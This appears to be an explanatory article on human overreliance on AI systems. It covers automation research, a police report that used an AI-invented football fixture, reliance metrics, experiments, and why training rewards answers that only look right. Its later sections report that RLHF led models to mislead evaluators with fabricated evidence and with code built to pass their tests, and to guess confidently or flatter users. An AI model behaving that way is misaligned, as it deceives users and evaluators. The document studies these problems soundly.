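# Overreliance on AI systems that overstate their abilities, and how to make them reliable and controllable

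## What overreliance means, and how it differs from trust

Overreliance on an AI system means accepting its output or actions when they are wrong, or relying on it beyond its demonstrated ability. Underreliance, the opposite error, means rejecting output that is right. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, described both errors in aircraft, ships and industrial plants decades before language models existed. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text by predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots and AI search assistants run on such models and have brought these errors into ordinary office work.

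For example, West Midlands Police had to advise Birmingham's safety advisory group, a local body that considers the risks of large public events, about a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The force's report of 24 October 2025 listed Maccabi's most recent UK match as a game against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, which never took place. Cooke (2026) reports in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, that one interviewee traced the error to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built on language models, and called it "an AI hallucination". The chief constable had told MPs that the force did not use AI. He later wrote to them to correct this and apologise, according to PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament after admitting a major and controversial policy*.

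The dates do not support press accounts that blamed the AI error for the ban on Maccabi's supporters. The advisory group settled on a zero ticket allocation on 16 October, eight days before the report. Cooke also lists seven other inaccuracies in the report, most of which exaggerated the disorder at an earlier match in Amsterdam, and he attributes the slant to confirmation bias. Still, the group's chair meant to use the report to review the decision, and the false fixture would have been very easy to catch. The chief constable told MPs that staff had searched the web because they could not find the match in the system that football officers normally use. If so, the specialist system correctly had no record of the match, and the force relied on the search result instead. Cooke found that the force had not properly validated all the material it used. In August 2026 the IOPC, the police complaints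 body for England and Wales, was still investigating an allegation that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings.

Copilot may well find real matches most of the time. That is a reason to start with it, but it does not show that this particular match happened.

It is hard to say how common such cases are. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) used three language models to label 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents. The yearly number involving overreliance grew between 2015 and 2025 as more organisations deployed AI, and such cases made up a sustained share of all the incidents. The database includes only what people chose to report, so the counts indicate a trend but can't be used to calculate how often overreliance occurs.

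### Origins in the study of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses process plants where designers had automated the routine work and kept a human operator for emergencies. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the remaining tasks. These usually include watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail. Operators lose manual skill without practice, yet they usually have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and they need more skill than usual.

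Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. The plant also asks the operator to judge whether the controller is doing the job properly, even though it installed the controller because it does the job better than the operator.

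Looking for the one false sentence in a page of competent AI-written text is similar to monitoring an automated process, except that a reader can usually stop and look something up, while the operator of a fast process may have only seconds.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined terms that the field still uses. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, commonly because of frequent false alarms. Abuse is the automation of a function by designers and managers without regard for how it affects the people who work with it. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so a careless user may not be solely to blame.

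### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguish trust from reliance, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that can follow. In their account, beliefs about a system shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow.

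Circumstances often make people rely on a system more or less than they trust it. An operator may trust an automatic control but have no time to switch it on. A clerk with a long queue of letters may distrust the drafting software and send its drafts anyway. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance independently of trust, and Ibrahim and colleagues add the wish to save time and curiosity about what a system can do. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a weak guide to whether people rely on a system well. Raees and Papangelis (2026) drew the same conclusion in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental studies. In the Birmingham case, the force's behaviour is on record, but how much anyone there trusted Copilot is unknown.

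Trust still matters because it makes people more or less likely to rely on a system, and Lee and See described several ways it can fail to fit the system. Their main term is calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. (Researchers also use the word for the match between a system's stated confidence and its rate of success.) Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's abilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Lee and See's examples of overtrust include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. For distrust, they describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

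Trust can also be too coarse. It has poor resolution when large differences in a system's ability produce only small differences in how much people trust it, and low specificity when people trust the system as a whole without distinguishing its functions. General-purpose chatbots encourage coarse trust because they handle very different tasks in the same window. A user can ask a chatbot to summarise a pasted letter and then to name a football match from 2023, with little to indicate that the two tasks carry different risks.

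### Counting the errors

Appropriate reliance, in the usual definition, means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. That gives four possible outcomes, which Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis from Microsoft, arrange in a two-by-two matrix. Suppose a system gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 90 are right, and a user accepts 85 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones:

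| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (90) | 85: correct reliance on the AI | 5: underreliance |
| Advice is wrong (10) | 4: overreliance | 6: correct self-reliance |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong advice that the user accepts, here 4 of 10, or 40%. The underreliance rate is the share of right advice that the user rejects, here 5 of 90, or 5.6%. Each rate has its own denominator, and a single figure for agreement with the AI mixes the two. This user is user B, and two others receive the same advice. User A accepts everything, while user C accepts all 10 wrong pieces and only 79 of the 90 right ones. The last column assumes yes-or-no questions, so rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right answer.

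| User | Agreement with the AI | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 90 |
| B | 89% | 40% | 5.6% | 91 |
| C | 89% | 100% | 12.2% | 79 |

A has the highest agreement score but caught none of the errors. B and C have the same agreement score, although B caught six errors, while C caught none and rejected 11 good answers. Overall accuracy is well below the others for C but barely differs between A and B, because B's five needless rejections nearly cancel out its six catches. Whether B's way of working is better than A's depends on how serious each kind of error is, which none of these percentages measures.

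The overreliance rate also has a weakness, because it is measured only on the system's wrong answers. Even ten wrong answers are a small sample, and a system that is right 99 times in 100 gives only one per hundred answers. A user's measured rate on that hundred can only be 0% or 100%. It therefore takes longer to learn whether users would notice a failure as the system gets more accurate.

The four cells also don't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore ask participants for their own answer before showing them the advice. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight cases. Suppose B's first answer was already wrong on 3 of the 4 wrong pieces of advice that B accepted. On those three, the AI only confirmed a mistake. On the other seven pieces of wrong advice, B started out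 right, kept the right answer six times and switched to a wrong one once. Under a newer measure, relative self-reliance, B scores 6 out of 7, or about 86%, which sounds much better than a 40% overreliance rate but describes the same behaviour. The newer measure isolates the AI's influence but leaves out the three confirmed mistakes, which can do just as much harm. Ten of the 22 studies use the older approach and ten use the newer one, so their results are hard to compare.

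A more basic objection is that "appropriate" reliance can be judged by outcome or by strategy. Passi and colleagues use an example from Fok and Weld, in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person feels unsure and follows the AI on a rare occasion when it is wrong, this counts as overreliance when judged by outcome, but as a strategy it was appropriate because the AI was likely to do better than the person. User A could be in this position. If User A would get 60 of the 100 questions right alone and cannot tell good advice from bad, accepting all of the advice is the best strategy.

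The strategic reading seems the fairer way to judge a person, and it is the only usable one when nobody knows the right answer or an output is partly correct. But it excuses little in Birmingham, because the force could have checked with almost no effort. It also depends on having some evidence of how often the system is right at the task.

### Capability, reliability and controllability

The tables describe a system that gives advice for a person to accept or reject, but a growing share of AI products are agents, language models that take actions through software tools over many steps. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. The transcript is the full record of an agent's messages, tool calls and their results. An agent may take hundreds of actions on one instruction and end with a short summary. A user who accepts the summary without opening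 the transcript relies on all of those actions.

When people ask whether an AI system is good enough, especially an agent, they tend to merge several questions, including those of capability and reliability. Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, and developers usually report it as an average score. Reliability is how dependably the system performs its intended function under stated conditions, across repeated use. An agent that repairs a software fault in one attempt out of three is capable of repairing it, but few people would leave it to work alone overnight. One successful attempt is weak evidence that the next will succeed, because the same input to a generative system can produce different outputs, as Passi and colleagues point out.

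Controllability is the operator's power to limit, observe, interrupt, correct and undo what a system does. It can be high even where reliability is low. A poor spell-checker, for example, does little damage if it changes nothing without a click. High reliability with low controllability is more dangerous. MITRE's *The Cult of AI*, part of a collection of AI failures from the American non-profit research organisation, describes the Boeing 737 MAX, which carried new software that could override the pilots' commands in rare but dangerous situations. The pilot manual did not mention the software, so pilots could hardly supervise it, however well it worked on an ordinary flight.

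MITRE argues that people perceive AI to be more mature than it is. It says AI works well when its developers and deployers have defined the task and understand the environment, and that trouble starts when they take a success as proof that the system has abilities it lacks. Victories at chess, Go and StarCraft encouraged that assumption. Uber's self-driving car could recognise pedestrians in or near a crosswalk, but its developers had not programmed it to recognise jaywalkers. Amazon wanted software that would pick the best five from a hundred résumés, but the system learned from the company's earlier hiring and strongly preferred men. Amazon abandoned it in 2017.

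These examples are anecdotes from the 2010s, and current systems can do far more. But MITRE asks whether anyone has evidence for the task at hand, and greater capability is not that evidence. Defined strictly enough to be useful, demonstrated maturity means evidence that a system performs this task, in these conditions, as dependably as the task requires. Engineers use "operating envelope" for the users, inputs, tools and conditions that such a claim covers. For most jobs, a high score on a general test comes from outside the envelope, and so does a colleague's good experience with a different job.

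MITRE also describes two attitudes that roughly match the two errors of reliance. "Pixie dusters" believe that AI applies almost anywhere and want it deployed immediately. "Perfectionists" demand flawless performance and reject tools that would have helped. When pixie dusters' inflated hopes collapse, they may become somewhat like perfectionists and refuse even suitable applications.

### Weaknesses that stay out of sight

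Systems often fail in ways that users can't easily see, even when no one intends to deceive them, so users are slower to correct a mistaken impression. Bainbridge gives the example of an ordinary control loop, in which the controller compensates for a developing fault and holds the readings steady, so the operator sees nothing unusual until the fault is beyond control. She concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

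Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models' errors tend to be hard to detect because invented content comes in the same fluent and often confident language as accurate content. The invented West Ham fixture, for example, had an opponent, a competition, a stage of that competition and a date, as a real one would. Passi and colleagues find that users often take the fluency, length and speed of an output as signs of its accuracy.

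Training can make this worse. Developers refine many models with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that a grader scores highly. When the scores come from human raters' judgments, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters cannot mark down errors they do not notice, so a polished wrong answer may score as high as a correct one, and training then reinforces both the polish and the mistake.

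## How people come to rely on AI too much

People usually ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they have little besides the reply itself to judge it by. A fluent answer makes them less aware of how little they know, and because it looks fine, they see little reason to spend time checking it. If the next twenty answers also look fine, they check less and less. Researchers have evidence for each of these steps, though much more for some than for others, and each of the main experiments tests only part of the sequence.

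### Reading confidence into an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well people can judge from an answer's wording how likely it is to be right. A language model predicts text by assigning probabilities, so researchers can measure its confidence in a multiple-choice answer as the probability it gives to the option it picks. Users don't normally see this number. Participants saw only the model's explanation ("The answer is A because ...") and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

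The researchers then compared how well the models' confidence and the readers' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the readers' scored about 0.59 to 0.60. So the models' internal confidence contained a good deal of information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of it reached the readers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by overestimating the models' accuracy.

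Longer explanations raised readers' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. An explanation that began "I am not sure" lowered their confidence sharply, so part of the problem is that ordinary answers seldom express doubt when they should.

The models in these experiments (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are old, and the researchers picked questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time. The gap may well differ in size for current systems, although users still have to judge their answers mostly by the wording.

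### When "I don't know" disappears

Someone who can't judge whether an answer is right can still decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI affects that choice. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. All of them could decline to answer, and some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong.

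The researchers chose the questions because, if advice is usually good, it makes sense for people to follow it, and a fall in "I don't know" answers would not be evidence of overreliance.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people with AI. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers from the same model. This time, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for people with AI.

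Across the groups that were not paid for accuracy, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. People with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right. The advice must therefore have replaced some correct answers that people would otherwise have given, as well as supplying answers to questions they would have skipped. Only one of the experiments measured confidence. Among its participants who were not paid for accuracy, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

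Three of the experiments also paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for declining to answer. Payment helped a little. In the experiment that repeated these terms beside every question, paid participants asked the AI for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants.

| Answers in that experiment | Declined | Correct |
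|---|---|---|
| No AI, unpaid | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, paid | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, unpaid | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, paid | 8% | 16% |

At these rates, a paid participant with AI lost about 6 cents a question on average, and one without AI lost about half a cent. Anyone who declined all six questions would have lost nothing. The researchers had predicted that payment would increase declining less among participants with AI, but the increase was similar in both groups.

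The last experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically, much as search engines now place AI summaries above their results. The rate of declining fell from 35% to 1% among unpaid participants, so the effect does not depend on people choosing to ask the AI.

This design cannot show the error rate in ordinary use, because the researchers picked questions that the AI would get wrong. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. If an assistant is usually right, fewer "I don't know" answers would mostly be welcome, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether these answers would fall as steeply with such an assistant.

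Boredom may also explain part of the effect. The researchers counted blank answers and random typing as "I don't know", so some of the people who declined to answer may have been bored, and bored participants who had an AI button could copy its answer. But people who copied an answer just to finish had little reason to report high confidence in it, so the rise in confidence suggests that boredom was not the only cause.

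### Following a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave the same people both good and bad advice. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants in total and used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

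Participants with AI access had a chat window running GPT-4o beside each puzzle, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short rationale. In the first experiment, people without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with AI solved 71.0% when the assistant was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one, including puzzles on which they never opened the chat.

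Press accounts give both 79.8% and 73.2% as the rate at which people accepted wrong answers, and both figures come from the paper. The 79.8% figure is the share of wrong answers that participants in the first experiment followed once they had opened the chat about that puzzle. The 73.2% figure is the same measure pooled across all the experiments, including the conditions with a time limit or payment.

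Both numbers are shares of the puzzles on which participants opened the chat, not of people or of all puzzles. In the first experiment, participants opened the chat on only 52.8% of the puzzles where it was set to give a wrong answer, so they accepted the wrong answer on roughly two in five of all such puzzles.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The data don't fully support this term, because they don't distinguish participants who read the rationale carefully and found it convincing from those who copied the number without reading. The AI's wrong answers were also ones that people tend to reach alone, since more than half of the unaided answers were incorrect. Still, access to the assistant raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0% even though about half its answers were wrong, and participants who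 received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they had asked for, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), which suggests that they became more selective and not just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and few office workers get feedback that quickly.

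The improvement is also less impressive when compared with how the same people did without AI. Each participant solved one puzzle without AI, and the rewards and feedback raised success on it from 42.4% to 64.2%. On puzzles with wrong advice available, success rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. Wrong advice therefore lowered success by about 12 percentage points in the control group and about 19 in the motivated group. The difference between those two drops may be noise, but there is no sign that motivation prevented the drop.

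In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday AI use.

### Deciding whether to check

An ordinary user can check a chatbot's answer by opening another tab and looking it up. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three answers were right and three were wrong. A button on each page opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

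Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on habit. Eighty-two looked at sources other than AI for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who generally trusted chatbots checked less. Participants searched the web more when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, but whether its answer was wrong made no detectable difference. The share who checked every question may be higher than in daily life, because participants knew that software was recording their browsing and had a search button in front of them.

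People who visited more ordinary web pages to check were no more accurate, although those who consulted other AI tools were. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which search results conflict, so a web search probably helps more with an easier fact, such as whether a particular football match took place.

Half the participants used a warm chatbot that greeted each question with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. They agreed with its wrong answers more often than people who used the neutral version (p = .030, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if warmth had no effect). But warmth had no significant effect on participants' checking, or on their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. Yazan and colleagues call warmth's influence on reliance "critical", which is too strong for one modest result among many statistical tests, though the result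 does justify a larger experiment.

Checking a model's output takes time and attention, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people may accept the output when a task demands more of these than they can give. The experimental evidence on time pressure is mixed. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit did not reliably change how selectively people followed right and wrong advice once they had opened the chat. In the pooled analysis, time pressure did make people more likely to follow a wrong answer, but the effect was only just statistically significant (p = .044).

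### After a run of good answers

A run of correct answers may plausibly make users careless, but recent chatbot experiments hardly test this because they last only a few questions. Yazan and colleagues found that whether the chatbot got its first question right had no significant effect on how often people agreed with it overall.

Older research on automation provides better evidence. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), asked people to supervise an automated monitoring system in a flight simulation while they did other tasks. People missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. This fits Bainbridge's account of the plant operator with nothing to do. The effect may be weaker with chatbots, because reading an argument is a different task from watching engine readings.

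People can misjudge how much an AI tool helps them even after using it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied sixteen experienced programmers as they worked through 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

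The slowdown is no longer a good guide to current tools. In a February 2026 follow-up, METR estimated that programmers from the 2025 trial took 18% less time with AI and that newly recruited ones took 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some programmers had refused to take part or had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and those may be the tasks on which AI helps most. The 2025 trial still matters for overreliance because it showed that skilled people doing familiar work believed a tool was saving them time when it was slowing them down, so a user's impression that AI helps is weak evidence that it does.

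### Loss of skill

People who hand a task to AI for long enough may lose skill, as Bainbridge's operators did, and become worse at noticing when the AI does the task badly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this at four centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible polyps during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

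The International AI Safety Report 2026, an international review of research on advanced AI, cites this study. The study is a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial of exposure to AI, and workload, the mix of patients or something else at the centres may have changed over the same months. It also covered only experienced doctors and a short period, so it can't show whether the decline continues or whether practice without the software would reverse it. The result is a serious warning about one skill, but it provides little evidence about how chatbots affect writing or reasoning, because the software recognises images and is not a chatbot.

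Losing a skill is sometimes acceptable. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of mental arithmetic, a narrow skill for which calculators are highly reliable and errors usually do little harm. They argue that language models could weaken broader, connected abilities, such as critical reasoning and judgment, while still being unreliable at the tasks people give them. They also distinguish overreliance in a particular case from dependence, a lasting pattern of letting a system do what one could do oneself. A person who depends on a system that is always right can still be unable to do the task when the system is unavailable.

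### Rejecting good advice

The same experiments also show underreliance. When participants in the study by Yazan and colleagues thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, they were much more likely to reject its answer, even if it was right. This suspicion also helped them reject wrong answers.

People can also lose accuracy by trusting their own judgment over a model's. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They would have been slightly more accurate if they had always agreed with the model.

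People may resist some kinds of advice more than others. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes a lie-detection experiment in which participants saw predictions, at five levels of confidence, from a model that was right either 54% or 89% of the time. Participants wrongly rejected confident judgments that someone was lying, perhaps partly because accusing a person of lying is a serious step.

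Ibrahim and colleagues list other sources of underreliance, including past machine errors, systems that are hard to interpret, and users who overestimate their own ability. Research on "algorithm aversion" has found that people may abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than they are. An interface warning meant to encourage checking can therefore replace overreliance with underreliance if it only makes users more suspicious.

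### When heavy reliance is reasonable

Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their results support this. In their first experiment, people with an AI assistant solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people working alone, even though the assistant was wrong about half the time. If their behaviour had stayed the same, they would have done as well as people working alone with an assistant that was right on only 36% of the puzzles. The threshold is this low because many people would have made the same mistakes without help. Following the AI was much harder to defend on the film questions, where wrong advice replaced right answers and people could have declined to answer.

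Relying heavily on a system that is more accurate than the user can make sense, even for someone able to find some of its errors, if checking takes more time than it saves. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, and a ten-minute check would catch 80% of its errors. Each check then has a 4% chance of catching an error (5% × 80%), so it saves time on average only if an uncaught error would waste more than 250 minutes of work, a little over four hours. If the system is right 99% of the time, the chance falls to 0.8% and the threshold rises to nearly 21 hours.

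By this reasoning, a person drafting an informal email can skip the check, but a doctor choosing a dose should not. But this calculation requires knowing how accurate the system is, and users can't determine that from the tone of its answers or their own impression. Errors also accumulate even when each decision to skip a check is sensible. Someone who accepts a thousand answers from a system that is right 99% of the time will accept about ten wrong ones.

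## How training rewards answers that look right

The wrong answers that users accept usually read much like right ones, and the way developers train language models helps explain why. A model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then refine it in post-training, using example answers, human ratings and tasks that software can score. Each stage can produce confident errors in its own way. Mathematical proofs support some parts of this explanation, experiments support others, and a few are still inference.

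### Pretraining and facts that appear once

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Models repeat mistakes from their training documents, but Kalai and colleagues proved that a pretrained model would make errors even if every document were correct. They showed that generating valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors.

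Picture a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are errors chosen at random. A language model can take this test because it gives every statement a probability. If there are |E| possible errors, the rule is to mark a statement as valid when the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|. The theorem then sets a minimum for the share of errors in the text that the model generates:

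generation error rate ≥ 2 × (test error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, which is often small compared with |E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in real text.

A model can fail the test in two ways, and both lead it to write errors. It can give a false statement a probability above the threshold, and will then tend to generate it. Or it can give many true statements a probability below the threshold. A calibrated model still generates low-probability statements about as often as they occur in real text, and most of the ones it generates will be false because there are far more possible errors than truths.

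A model can learn spelling and grammar because they follow patterns, but birthdays don't follow any. If the training documents never mention someone's birthday, the model can't work it out, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

The same reasoning gives a rough error rate. Many documents mention Einstein's birthday, while another person's may appear in a single obituary. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the chance of seeing something new from the share of past observations that occurred only once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training documents appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays in further documents of the same kind would be new to the model. A calibrated model generates unseen birthdays at about that rate and has to make them up, so Kalai and colleagues expect it to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The share of facts seen once estimates how much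 the model has missed, and the model may well get those particular facts right.

This second result holds for an idealised case in which the right answers are random and unrelated to one another, each fact can be written in only one way, and the questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. "I don't know" counts as valid. More realistic conditions, such as errors in the documents, should raise the error rate. The definition of an error also matters. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version of the theory, a model trained on Wikipedia counted as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement was true.

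Calibration is the theorem's most important assumption. Pretraining pushes models towards it, because a model with a large δ could fit its training text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. But the theorem allows a badly calibrated model to avoid hallucinating. For example, a program that looks up answers in a database, does sums with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. The theorem applies to pretrained models, and developers change their chatbots a good deal after pretraining.

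In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala described the paper he co-wrote as "entirely theoretical". The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), cites an experimental study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the link between hallucination and facts that appear only once in the training data. That link does not explain why models have often invented references to books and articles, which tend to appear on many web pages. Kalai and colleagues discuss this case and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

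### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the usual ways of scoring models work against this. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Declining scores 0, so answering is better whenever p is above zero, even if the answer is a wild guess.

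A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Choose a threshold t and take away t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, while "I don't know" still scores 0. The expected score for answering is now

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p exceeds t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it is worth giving. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and "I don't know" is better.

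Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. At one point per correct answer, a model that declines the other 40 scores 60. A model that guesses gets about 4 of them right and scores about 64, but it also gives about 36 wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, the guessing model would score about −44.

A similar real case comes from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which declined more often and made far fewer errors. Nine of the ten popular tests they also examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that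 contains a hallucination.

The arithmetic is certain, but its effect on the models people use is less certain. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose their data, methods and finished models partly by test scores, so a scoring rule that favours guessing will favour models that guess. This inference is plausible, but they did not retrain any model under a different rule. The link is more direct when developers use reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. If the grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the training itself rewards guessing.

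### Ratings from people who can't check everything

Many requests to chatbots have no answer key, so developers use RLHF. Human raters judge only a sample of outputs, and a reward model learns to predict their ratings and scores the language model's outputs during training. Because the reward model learns from wrong answers that raters approved as well as right ones, the language model can raise its score by becoming either more accurate or more convincing.

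Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's answers correct more often or only makes people approve them more often, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could measure approval and correctness separately, before and after RLHF.

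For the first task, they tried one reward model trained on human judgments of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the outputs of two models.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
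| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so they compare how convincing its mistakes were. The evaluators were no lazier with the outputs produced after RLHF, and those checking programs spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests.

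After RLHF, the question-answering model produced more convincing made-up evidence, including statistics, and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests evaluators tended to run. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The pre-RLHF version passed 58.3%, and its mistake was easier to find.

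When Wen and colleagues rewarded outputs for being correct instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. The training method was otherwise the same, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

These measurements are now mainly of historical interest because the models were small even for 2024. The programming reward only imitated human ratings, by giving credit to any program that passed the two simplest tests. RLHF can also make models more accurate in some respects. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which it reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, perhaps because raters can often recognise such errors.

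### Confident and agreeable answers

Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, wordy or sycophantic (agreeing with views the user had expressed). A reward model trained on such ratings can also score such answers highly. In a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues, a language model trained against a reward model built from Stack Exchange votes learned to write long answers of lower quality.

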